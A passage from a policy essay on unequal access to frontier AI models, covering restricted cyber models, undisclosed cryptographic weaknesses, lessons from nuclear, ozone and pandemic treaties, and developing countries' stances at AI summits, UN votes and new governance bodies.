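The same restriction would make one country safer and the other less safe, even though it reduced the number of capable attackers facing both. A study that counted total attacks worldwide could therefore conclude that the restriction worked and miss the harm to the second country. The figures in this example are invented, and no one has measured the actual share of unrepaired systems.

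Access has stayed unequal while the warnings have become more urgent. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that on 27 August OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies said organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks on targets such as hospitals and water-treatment plants. Five days later, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI said that its new Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and that only trusted testers would get the strongest capabilities at first. Restricting access in this way is consistent with the warning if the testers protect water plants, but it does little for a plant that has no connection to any of them.

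### Where shared repairs stop

Defenders of restriction can reply that repairs to widely used software also protect people who cannot use Mythos. This argument is strong in the case of phones and laptops that update themselves, so counting the countries on Anthropic's list exaggerates how many people the programme leaves unprotected.

The argument is weaker for old systems. Just Security warns that under-resourced schools, hospitals and utilities often depend on software that has no patches, and FinDev Gateway describes banks that have connected decades-old programs to the internet. Rich countries have this problem too. In *Cyber chief* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations exposed to longstanding weaknesses that AI can uncover. Replacing an old system takes money, so the poorest organisations will probably keep theirs longest.

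There is a different gap in the security of local software. Amazon and Microsoft have good reasons to scan code that millions of their customers use, but not the program that a small company in Kampala wrote for 40 savings groups. A flaw in that program stays until somebody local looks for it, and an open-weight model may be the best tool that person can get.

A security update protects a computer only once it is installed. In 2017 the WannaCry worm disrupted hospitals across England and, by Chatham House's count, more than 200,000 computer systems worldwide, even though Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier. Organisations still take weeks or months to install updates, according to Just Security, and one with a single technician may take longer because updates sometimes break other programs and need testing.

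Publishing a security fix can make organisations that are slow to install it less safe, because attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new. Researchers at Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had done this with fixes for Firefox, whose developers publish corrected code before the update reaches users. For six releases, the model produced working attacks that needed only one click from the victim, for roughly $1,000 each. Developers can reduce this danger by sending out updates sooner after publishing the fix, but a clinic whose only technician visits once a month would still have to wait for that visit to install them.

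Glasswing members have a head start in repairing flaws because they can use a restricted model, but people with an open-weight model can use the published repairs to find places to attack. Users who install updates quickly still benefit. For everyone else, a large number of repairs could lead to more attacks than the original flaws would have, because many of those flaws might have stayed hidden for years.

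### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which Anthropic published in the summer of 2026, describes how researchers used its model Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and to improve an attack on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use, so cryptographers anywhere could study the results without endangering anyone.

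The discoveries announced in December are more serious, and far fewer people know what they are. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. The companies say that the public faces no immediate threat, and that the weaknesses do not affect the new American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers.

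Some US allies learned of a discovery that threatens encryption before the public did. Britain's NCSC heard about it from its American partner through classified channels, and the NCSC's chief technology officer confirmed that it was new and valid (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). It is unclear which other governments know the details. The US National Security Agency issued public guidance on 2 December, but it is aimed mainly at America's own classified and military networks and their contractors (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

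There are good reasons for the secrecy. Publishing the methods now would help attackers immediately and most defenders much later. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so organisations have to replace the encryption rather than make a small change to the code. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which know exactly what is wrong, expect to need until the first half of 2027. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, accepts that labs should keep doing this research but objects to how the government has handled the results. He wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them talk, and he wants NIST, the civilian standards body, to speak for the government instead of the NSA.

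People who do not know which algorithms are affected cannot easily decide what to replace first. Suppose a central bank has 100 systems, ten of which use a weakened algorithm, and can replace the encryption in one system each week. It could fix the ten in ten weeks if it knew which they were, but working in random order, it would need about 92 weeks on average to reach the last of them. The bank can improve on random order by starting with its most important systems and by consulting the NSA's guidance, which lists several methods to remove, including some that websites commonly use. But nobody has told the bank whether the listed methods are the ones with the new weaknesses.

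Unlike Mythos, the remedy is available to everyone. NIST has published the post-quantum encryption standards, and a bank in any country may use them. Large cloud companies will also do much of the work for their customers. *What the NSA's Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means* (Segal, 2026) predicts that small firms will benefit from this, but that those that keep critical data on their own networks will struggle. A ministry that moved its records onto local servers to escape foreign control will also have to find its own engineers to make the change.

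## Whether promised access has won support for other treaties

People who want to exchange AI access for safety commitments often point to older treaties that offered countries technology, money or medicine in return for restraint. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and the Pandemic Agreement all made such offers. Only the Montreal Protocol provides fairly good evidence that a benefit brought in countries that would otherwise have stayed out, and its trade restrictions also pushed those countries to join.

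A government may join a treaty because it shares the aim, because members get something, or because outsiders suffer. Let A be the value it places on its own contribution to the aim, B the benefits that only members receive, P the penalties that only outsiders face, and C the cost of membership. It should join if

A + B + P > C

Suppose A is 20, B is 60, P is 40 and C is 100. The government joins because A, B and P add up to 120, which is more than C. Without the benefits the total would have been 60, and without the penalties it would have been 80, so the government needed both to join and its decision can't be credited to either alone. If A were 110, the government would have joined anyway, and the benefits would have made no difference to its decision. A benefit that outsiders can also get does not count towards B, however generous it is.

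### The nuclear promise

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. Five states that already had weapons could keep them but promised to negotiate on disarmament. The offer of access is in Article IV, which recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all parties to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Hymans (2011) traces the idea of this offer to President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" proposal of 1953. The article sets no amount, deadline or list of suppliers, so a disappointed government cannot easily prove a breach.

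The IAEA's technical cooperation programme is the most visible form of this help. It trains staff and supplies equipment, largely for uses such as radiotherapy, plant breeding and tracing groundwater. *Nuclear Technical Cooperation* (Ford 2018), a speech for the US government, presented such work as a benefit of the non-proliferation system for developing countries. But the fund that pays for most of it has aimed to raise only about €90 million a year this decade. That is about €600,000 for each of roughly 150 countries, which might equip part of a cancer clinic but would be unlikely to persuade a government that feared for its security to give up nuclear weapons.

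The programme also serves IAEA members whether or not they have signed the treaty, so this aid adds nothing to B. India and Pakistan never signed, and both have received help.

Reactors and fuel are worth far more, and countries get them through deals between governments. Fuhrmann, in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, analysed more than 2,000 such agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Suppliers mostly used them to strengthen strategic relationships, and there was very little evidence that non-proliferation guided their choices. For much of this period, then, being a useful strategic partner could help a country get reactors and fuel more than signing the treaty did.

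Suppliers sometimes required buyers to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. South Korea ratified it in 1975 after Canada made ratification a condition of selling it a power reactor, although the United States was also pressing South Korea to drop a secret weapons programme. After India's nuclear test in 1974, the main exporters gradually made full inspections a condition of most sales. In 2008 they exempted India, which had still not signed the treaty. The exemption may have made sense as diplomacy, but loyal members could conclude that a country with a big enough market can get nuclear trade without accepting the treaty's limits.

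Nearly every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Many had no prospect of building a weapon and wanted their neighbours to promise not to build one, so they gave up little by joining, and their neighbours' promises may have been reason enough. Others joined under pressure from a superpower. Near-universal membership is therefore weak evidence that countries joined because of Article IV, which promises access to peaceful nuclear technology.

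### Whether nuclear aid restrained anyone

Some critics say that nuclear aid helped countries build the weapons it was supposed to discourage. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) uses the data on agreements to compare countries that received civilian help with those that did not. Recipients were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed, especially if they also faced a security threat. Fuhrmann argues that civilian projects supply materials and trained people, which makes a bomb look cheaper and more achievable.

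According to a guest post for the Council on Foreign Relations, India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied, and Iraq probably had military plans for the French-supplied reactor that Israel bombed. The Soviet Union trained North Korean scientists, and the United States trained South African ones.

These cases don't show how large the effect was. Only about 20 countries began a weapons programme in the twentieth century, so a few disputed classifications could change the statistics. The great majority of the 2,000 agreements led to no weapons programme. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, since a government that already wants a bomb has an extra reason to ask for a reactor. Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues debated the findings with Fuhrmann in the journal that had published them, in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear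 Weapons* (2010). In separate work, Kroenig had emphasised "sensitive" assistance, such as plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium, over ordinary civilian help.

In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow examined the IAEA's own aid programme, singling out projects on the nuclear fuel cycle, which covers the production, use and reprocessing of nuclear fuel. They found that states that received this kind of help were more likely to pursue weapons. The finding is awkward for the nuclear bargain, because the agency that runs the aid programme also inspects for diversion of nuclear material to weapons. It is a much weaker argument against supplying radiotherapy machines, which are not part of the fuel cycle.

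Other researchers think civilian nuclear programmes can hold back the development of nuclear weapons. Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) found that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire the bomb. The programmes raise technical ability, but they also attract scrutiny, and a country that depends on foreign reactors and fuel has more to lose from sanctions. Miller attributes much of this result to governments that feared proliferation and acted to prevent it. Hymans argues that nuclear cooperation can even weaken a developing country's weapons effort, because it gives scientists careers elsewhere. His main case is Tito's Yugoslavia.

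Fuhrmann and Miller disagree less than their titles suggest, because Fuhrmann counted agreements and Miller counted power programmes. An agreement may provide little more than training and a research reactor, as in India and Iraq, so the recipient gains skills without depending much on the supplier, whereas a power station needs fuel for decades. Help that a supplier can cut off may restrain a recipient more than help it can keep, but neither study tested this directly.

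It also causes resentment. The Pakistani newspaper The Express Tribune argued in *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* (2026) that America had only "leased" its nuclear expertise and kept the right to withdraw it. Pakistan's experience is weak evidence against Article IV, since it never joined the treaty and the sanctions were a response to its weapons programme. But governments that did join may still conclude from that experience that their own access could be withdrawn.

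### The ozone fund

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cheap chemicals used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. CFCs destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet radiation. Rich countries had their own good reasons to act. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that cutting CFCs, even if no other country did, would bring Americans more than $1 trillion in benefits, mostly through fewer cancer deaths, at a cost of about $21 billion.

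India and China did not sign the Montreal Protocol, even though it gave developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person an extra ten years to make the cuts. Both countries used very little CFC per person, but they expected hundreds of millions of families to buy a first refrigerator, and they would have to get the substitutes from a few Western companies. The coming trade limits did not persuade them either. The protocol banned members from importing CFCs from non-members starting in 1990, with further limits to follow on exports to non-members and on products such as refrigerators.

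In June 1990 the Montreal Protocol's members met in London and agreed to end the use of CFCs altogether. They also created the Multilateral Fund, which pays the "incremental costs" of the change. If a factory would have spent $2 million on a new production line and the CFC-free version costs $2.6 million, the fund can pay the extra $600,000. Donors promised $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if India and China joined. Seven developing and seven rich countries sit on the fund's committee, and a contested decision needs a majority of each group.

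The London text also states that developing countries' capacity to meet their obligations will depend on whether the money and technology actually arrive. A country that has not received enough can notify the other members, who may not start non-compliance proceedings against it until they have met to consider the problem. Article IV of the nuclear treaty gives a disappointed member no comparable remedy.

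China joined in June 1991 and India in June 1992. The timing is decent evidence that the fund helped persuade them, because both governments had asked for money and technology, stayed out until these were promised, and joined soon afterward. It isn't conclusive, because the trade limits were tightening over the same two years, and China in particular hoped to sell refrigerators and other appliances abroad.

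Taiwan cut CFCs because of the trade limits alone. It is not a UN member, so it could not join the protocol or draw on the fund, but it followed the rich countries' schedule because the protocol let members trade normally with an outsider that could show it was complying. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett argues that the trade restrictions were central to the protocol's success and that payments made participation worthwhile for poorer countries. India had a large home market and fewer exports to lose than Taiwan, so the fund probably mattered more there. By 2009 every UN member had joined the protocol.

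The fund did not deliver everything India had wanted. Jayashree Watal recorded that an Indian company was quoted $25 million for the technology for HFC-134a, a substitute, when it thought $2 million to $8 million was fair. The fund could pay for equipment but could not make a patent owner sell at a reasonable price.

Its payments for closing factories were easier to check. In 1999 the committee agreed to give China $150 million and India $82 million to end CFC production, in instalments that depended on verified cuts. Scientists could also measure CFCs in the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one of them, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, and in 2019 a team using monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government tightened enforcement and emissions fell. The payments had not prevented illegal production, but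 other members could detect it without relying on China's own reports.

### Vaccines in exchange for pathogens

Developing countries have more to offer in the Pandemic Agreement, because new diseases often appear on their territory. A company that wants to make a vaccine needs a sample of the virus or its genetic sequence. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to WHO's laboratories, objecting that foreign companies would use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. WHO's members responded in 2011 with a framework for influenza, under which manufacturers sign contracts promising a share of future pandemic vaccines. There has been no flu pandemic since, so nobody knows whether the manufacturers would keep that promise.

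COVID-19 gave poorer countries more reason to want contracts. COVAX, the international scheme for sharing vaccines, aimed to supply two billion doses in 2021 and shipped fewer than half of them. By the end of that year, about three-quarters of people in high-income countries had received a dose, compared with fewer than a tenth in low-income ones. Rich countries contributed to this gap by buying early and in bulk, but India also held back exports from COVAX's largest supplier in the spring of 2021 to deal with its own outbreak. When South African scientists reported the Omicron variant that November, dozens of governments promptly banned flights from southern Africa. A country that reports a health threat quickly may therefore be penalized for it and still receive vaccines late.

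The World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but left out its central exchange, the system for pathogen access and benefit sharing (PABS). Under this system, countries would quickly share samples and sequences. In return, participating manufacturers would aim to supply WHO with 20% of their production during a pandemic, at least half of it donated and the rest at affordable prices, according to the Lowy Institute's *World Health Assembly adopts historic pandemic agreement*. *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2025) describes a fixed share as one of developing countries' key requests. The Third World Network, which campaigns on their behalf, complains that most of the agreement's other promises are voluntary.

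Countries cannot ratify the agreement until they settle the annex that contains these rules, so its record of membership is so far empty. In May 2026 the Assembly gave negotiators another year. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, explains that the two sides want different systems:

- The African countries' model would leave samples and raw data with the countries or regions that provide them. Users would have to accept binding terms before getting access.
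- The European Union's model would connect existing laboratories and databases under shared rules, with more than one way to get access.

More than 80 countries had submitted draft contracts by December 2025. The EU and other industrialised countries object to imposing full obligations on every user from the earliest stage of research, whether or not a product results. They fear this would slow research, burden small companies and encourage people to bypass the system. Muhoozi (2026), in *Legal experts reject WHO-proposed pathogen sharing model*, reports the opposite complaint from a group of legal experts, who warn that anonymous access to sequences would make users hard to trace and benefits hard to enforce.

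Developing countries have been fairly consistent in wanting contracts and benefits in return for sharing. When talks resumed in September, nearly every regional bloc that spoke stressed contracts (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). One delegate told the Third World Network that developing countries could not accept a duty to share unless they got access contracts and benefits early in an outbreak (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). In November Algeria, speaking for the African countries, rejected "access by design and benefit by convenience". Pakistan's delegate said countries would share quickly "when they can see what comes back" (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

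The ninth round of talks ended on 13 November without agreement. News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) reports that the Brazilian co-chair saw considerable progress on both access and benefits. More rounds will follow in January, February and March, and the deadline is May 2027. The United States, home to several leading vaccine makers, withdrew from the talks in January 2025, so a finished annex might still not cover part of the vaccine supply.

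All this shows that many governments consider benefits a condition of joining, and there is no comparable evidence for Article IV. Those governments might still accept a weaker deal in the end, but their negotiators would have good reason to hide that. The agreement includes no trade penalties for countries that stay out, so if countries do ratify it, the effect of benefits will be easier to separate from the effect of penalties.

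### What carries over to AI

The three treaties differ in whether countries outside them could get the promised benefit, whether the benefit was dangerous, and whether anyone could check that it had been delivered. Kinds of AI access differ in the same three ways.

| Benefit | Can members keep it from outsiders? | Does it add to the danger? | Can anyone check delivery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear aid | Yes, but suppliers often didn't | Yes for fuel-cycle skills, hardly for medicine | Individual projects, but not "the fullest possible exchange" |
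| Ozone fund | Yes | No, the new equipment reduced CFC use | Yes, by factory and by tonne |
| Pandemic vaccines | Yes, while supply is short | No | Yes, by counting doses |
| Hosted frontier model | Yes, until similar models spread | Yes for hacking, little for translation | Partly |
| Open weights | No, once published | As above, and nobody can withdraw them | Yes |
| Money for clinics or computing | Yes | Little for clinics, more for large computing clusters | Yes |

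Access to a hosted model is easier to limit to treaty members than most nuclear aid was, since a provider can refuse any customer. That advantage may not last, because Chinese companies already give away models that suit many users, whereas no rival group of countries offered China and India a competing ozone fund. A treaty that offered only ordinary models would give its members what they could already get from non-members. It would need to offer something scarcer, such as chips, money or help from the strongest cyber models. Publishing an open-weight model may do plenty of good, but it gives countries no reason to sign, because non-members can download it too.

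The strongest cyber models are also the ones for which the nuclear comparison is most worrying. A model that finds flaws in one bank's software can be used to attack another bank, whereas a CFC-free refrigerator doesn't help its owner destroy ozone. Brown and Kaplow's distinction suggests a way to divide the offer of access. Translation, medical and farming tools resemble radiotherapy, and providers could share them generously. Hacking and virology skills resemble the fuel cycle, so it would be safer to share the results, such as repaired software, than the skills. Miller's findings are another reason to prefer hosted access, which gives the recipient more to lose by cheating, but they don't address the recipient's fear that the supplier will cheat.

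Delivery is easiest to check when a treaty promises a measurable quantity. Scholefield and colleagues quote a description of computing power as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", and a treaty could promise a percentage of a provider's capacity, much as manufacturers would promise a percentage of their vaccines. Access to "frontier models" is vaguer. A provider could technically comply by supplying a weaker version, or by supplying the right one too late. Epoch AI recently estimated that open-weight models lag 6 to 7 months behind in hacking, so a promised cyber model that arrives after nine months may be no better than a free one. Negotiators could set a maximum delay after the first release and have an independent laboratory compare the version supplied to treaty members with the one sold in the United States.

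Ozone negotiators had some advantages that a treaty's wording cannot reproduce. CFCs came from a modest number of factories, substitutes existed or were nearly ready, and the rich countries were cutting their own use first. The American estimate also gave Washington a reason to pay, because CFCs from Indian refrigerators would have harmed Americans too. Under an AI treaty, leading states would have a similar reason only if they believed that development or misuse in poorer countries threatened them. Most of those countries have no frontier developer to give up and nothing equivalent to the virus samples that Indonesia withheld.

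The London clause that tied obligations to payment is easier to copy. An AI treaty could make a poorer country's duty to fund inspections or report on its data centres depend on receiving the promised computing time, but the duty not to train a dangerous model should apply whether or not that time arrives. A refrigerator factory that used CFCs for another year did a little more damage to the ozone layer, and the fund could still close it later, but nobody could recall a dangerous model published during that year.

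## How developing countries judge AI safety agreements

No treaty yet limits frontier AI, so developing countries have had nothing to sign or refuse, as they did with the ozone treaty. The evidence of their views comes from summit declarations, UN votes and speeches, much of it from before the US directive of June 2026. It shows fairly clearly what these governments want, but it is much weaker evidence on whether losing access to the best models has made them less willing to accept safety rules.

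### What gives an institution the right to make rules

A government may obey an international body because it benefits from membership or fears the consequences of refusing, without thinking the body has any right to give it orders. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) argue that a legitimate institution has this right, and that its members have a moral reason to follow its rules even if they don't approve of each one. This kind of support tends to last longer, because interests change and threats lose their force.

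Buchanan and Keohane reject three simpler tests of legitimacy:

- **Consent of all states.** Many governments abuse their own citizens and have no authority to pass on. Requiring everyone's consent would also give tyrannies a veto.
- **Consent of democratic states.** This is more plausible, but a small democracy can hardly afford to stay out of the World Trade Organization, so its signature is not really voluntary. Democracies also tend to neglect the interests of foreigners.
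- **Global democracy.** There is no worldwide political community that could give everyone an equal say, and none is in prospect.

Their own standard starts with the continuing consent of democracies that respect their citizens' rights. The institution must also avoid persistent serious injustice, deliver benefits that no feasible alternative would clearly improve on, and follow its declared goals and procedures. It must release enough information for outsiders to check its conduct, and let them challenge its aims and whom it answers to. Most of these conditions are matters of degree, and a body that fails one of them can still be legitimate if the alternative is bad enough. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, similarly allows an institution some legitimacy for its results, even if it is undemocratic and its members did not agree to it under fair conditions.

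The requirement for information would be the hardest for an AI safety body to meet. Buchanan and Keohane compare a secretive institution to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic look at the car, so the buyer can reasonably assume the worst. If a treaty body used classified tests to decide which models were too dangerous, as the NSA does under the American executive order, most members would be in that buyer's position. Buchanan and Keohane accept that negotiators who bargain in public may posture, but they would still make secrecy the exception that needs a justification.

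Developing countries also care whether an agreement's rules are applied equally. There is evidence that in the 1990s the International Monetary Fund relaxed its lending conditions for countries with powerful patrons. An AI body would damage its legitimacy in the same way if it excused allies of the United States or China from its rules.

Because the standard counts only the consent of democracies, an AI treaty could be legitimate without China's agreement and still be ineffective.

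### How access differs from a say

These conditions concern participation, procedure and results. A country has a fair say if it helps write the rules and can reopen them. The procedure is fair if officials publish their criteria, apply them evenly and hear appeals. The results are good if the institution reduces the danger and spreads the benefits, and access to a model belongs mainly in this category.

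A country can therefore have access without a say. Before the June directive, India reportedly had access to Mythos Preview, but Anthropic and the US government decided who else could use it. Conversely, El Salvador and Estonia jointly chaired the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, though neither is on the reported list of Glasswing countries.

Access to frontier AI affects how well a country can use its say in a safety agreement. A ministry that cannot test a model has to rely on someone else's assessment of its dangers. Fudan University, in Shanghai, published a report arguing that it is easy to add developing countries as signatories but much harder to enable them to evaluate models and regulate what they buy. This is a good point, but it is also convenient for any government that would rather offer these countries training than voting rights.

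Buchanan and Keohane warn against "duty dumping", which means assigning a duty to whichever institution happens to have the resources. On this view, a body that inspected frontier developers would not lose its right to make rules merely because it could have given Togo computing credits and didn't. To challenge the body's legitimacy on those grounds, Togo would have to show that the body owed it the credits, perhaps because the treaty had promised them or had cut off access to a model that people in Togo used to be able to buy.

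Both how international organisations make decisions and what they achieve affect how legitimate people think they are. The political scientists Lisa Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte and Jonas Tallberg found this in a survey experiment, published in 2019, that varied what people in four countries in different parts of the world were told about each. A wider range of qualities mattered for economic bodies than for those dealing with security or climate, so it is hard to predict which would matter for AI, which is both an economic and a security issue. The respondents were members of the public, and later work by the same researchers found that elites generally have more confidence in international organisations than ordinary citizens do. The results are therefore a poor guide to what a foreign ministry will accept.

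### Declarations at the AI summits

Governments have signed a declaration at each of the four main AI summits, and the number of signatories has roughly tripled.

| Summit | Signatories | Main subject | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Severe risks from the most capable models | None of the countries attending |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the EU | Thresholds for severe risks, innovation and inclusion | China |
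| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations | Open, inclusive and sustainable AI | United States, United Kingdom |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN farming fund | Wider access, skills and economic growth | Nigeria, Pakistan, South Africa |

This growth is weak evidence of rising support for safety rules, because the hosts invited more countries and asked less of them. At Bletchley Park, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda endorsed a warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The New Delhi text, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), does not mention catastrophe, sets no limits and uses the word "voluntary" ten times. On safety, the signatories recognise the importance of security and industry-led measures, and on access they "take note" of a non-binding charter for spreading AI resources more widely. A government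 with no interest in restricting AI could sign this text. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that both the United States and China signed it.

Developing countries played a central role in setting the tone of AI governance at the New Delhi summit, "if not yet the substance", according to DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026). Digital Watch's *Leaders' Plenary*, a summary of the leaders' speeches, reports that Brazil warned of domination by a few big technology companies and called for governance through the UN that includes poorer countries. Guyana and Bolivia wanted AI to serve everyone and asked for practical help for countries with little capacity of their own.

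Only 12 of Africa's 54 countries are on the New Delhi list. Nigeria and South Africa are not on it, though both had signed in Paris a year earlier. Neither is known to have objected to the Indian text, and a government may be missing because it sent nobody senior enough to sign. Pakistan may be absent because of its poor relations with India rather than its views on AI.

Comparing countries that have access with those that don't can also mislead. All 15 countries on the Financial Times's list of Glasswing members endorsed the declaration, compared with 74 (42%) of the other 177 UN members, leaving out the United States. Rich allies of the United States were more likely both to attend the summit and to get the model. Access itself can't explain the gap, because Anthropic did not announce Glasswing until April, about two months after the summit. Anyone who compares the same two groups after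 the directive will face the same problem.

### Votes at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly passed its first two resolutions on AI by consensus in 2024. The United States led the first, on safe AI for sustainable development, and China led the second, on building poorer countries' capacity. In August 2025, the Assembly set up the Global Dialogue and a scientific panel on AI, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The panel assesses research and publishes an annual report, but it cannot make rules.

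Consensus ended when the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026. The United States asked for a recorded vote and lost 117 to 2. Only Paraguay voted with it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said that the UN should not try to "regulate or stifle" strategic technologies, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*.

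The result was lopsided, but the 117 votes in favor came from only 61% of the membership. Seventy-two countries did not vote, and small missions miss votes for many reasons. Not every vote cast was about AI governance, either. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because it suspected that the Russian nominee had a conflict of interest. Paraguay and the United States opposed the panel but endorsed the New Delhi declaration later that month.

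Speakers who supported the panel wanted different things from it, which the count alone doesn't show. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries that often negotiates alongside China, wanted to be fairly included in shaping the rules. Britain emphasised independence and scientific rigour, and urged the panel to publish its operating procedures. China wanted it to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". These demands correspond quite closely to a fair say, a fair procedure and good results.

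### What developing countries asked for in Geneva

The Global Dialogue first met on 6 and 7 July, a week after the US government lifted its controls on Anthropic's models. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* says that all 193 UN members took part. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts delegations from 163 countries, which is probably more accurate, since full attendance is rare. The next session is due in New York in May 2027.

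The UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, says the Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives every government an equal seat. In the UN's transcript, *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, El Salvador's co-chair says that many states were eager to "finally have a say". But small delegations can make less use of an equal seat than large ones. At a preparatory meeting in April, the Group of 77 (2026) asked for travel support, information about interpreters, and a timetable without simultaneous sessions, because many of its members have small delegations. Whether these modest requests are met may affect a poor country's influence more than its formal right to speak does.

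In Geneva, the Group of 77 (2026) called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and the UN the "most legitimate and inclusive forum" for cooperation on it. The group accepted the usual principles of safe AI, including transparency and human oversight, but said they "must be accompanied by concrete support", meaning money, technology transfer, training, and fair access to data and infrastructure. That wording is the closest any joint statement by developing countries comes to setting a condition. The group's statement does not mention frontier models, export controls or the June directive.

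In April the group also asked for a discussion of how "unilateral coercive measures", a UN term that usually means sanctions, affect developing countries' ability to benefit from AI. It did not use the phrase in its July statement, although the directive would have been an obvious example. Perhaps the issue seemed less urgent once Washington had lifted the controls, or so many governments could not agree on how strongly to criticise the United States.

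Some of the complaints in Geneva were about dependence on foreign AI, which is nearly the opposite of exclusion from it. South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) warns that poorer countries may become more dependent on foreign AI, including systems trained on their own national data. A cheap subscription to an American model would help a country that feels shut out, but it would also make that country more dependent. The Dialogue's co-chairs seem to have recognized this difference, since their summary, quoted in UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, describes a need to build "capacity, not access alone".

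The Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries, cited the scientific panel's first report as proof that computing power, models and expertise are concentrated in too few places. IISD, a research institute that covers UN negotiations, instead leads its account with the panel's warning that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities.

The African Union's priorities are similar. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, describe the strategy it adopted in July 2024, which sorts the risks of AI into four kinds:

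- environmental risks, such as electronic waste and data centres' use of water
- risks from the systems themselves, such as bias and poor data protection
- structural risks, including unemployment, gender inequality and the gap in access to AI
- risks to African values, such as misinformation and the loss of local knowledge

Lack of access appears in these categories as a danger in its own right, alongside unemployment, but none of them covers engineered viruses or loss of control over advanced AI. An official who sees lack of access as a danger will not regard access as a favour to be returned with safety commitments.

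### China's cooperation organisation

On 16 July, ten days after the Geneva meeting opened, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) also names Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Ethiopia and Cameroon, and describes WAICO as an attempt to shape AI governance outside the UN system.

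These countries signed less than five weeks after the American directive, but the timing is weak evidence that the directive drove them towards China. Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, notes that China had proposed the body a year earlier and that no country had formally announced its membership until the signing. China had arranged the signing for the eve of its annual AI conference, and 29 governments rarely negotiate a founding agreement in five weeks. None of them is known to have given the directive as a reason for joining.

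Many governments apparently prefer to take part in every forum, and joining WAICO did not mean rejecting the others. These reports and Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) name 13 founders, including China and Laos. Eight of the 13 had endorsed the New Delhi declaration, as had the United States. Brazil called for governance through the UN in February, then co-founded WAICO, which is outside the UN, in July.

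India stayed out of the body, according to Outlook Business' *China's New AI Governance Body Explained*. The article also lists South Africa and Malaysia as founders, but the other reports do not, so their membership is uncertain. India's rivalry with China and its ambition to lead developing countries on AI could explain its absence at least as well as its reported access to Mythos.

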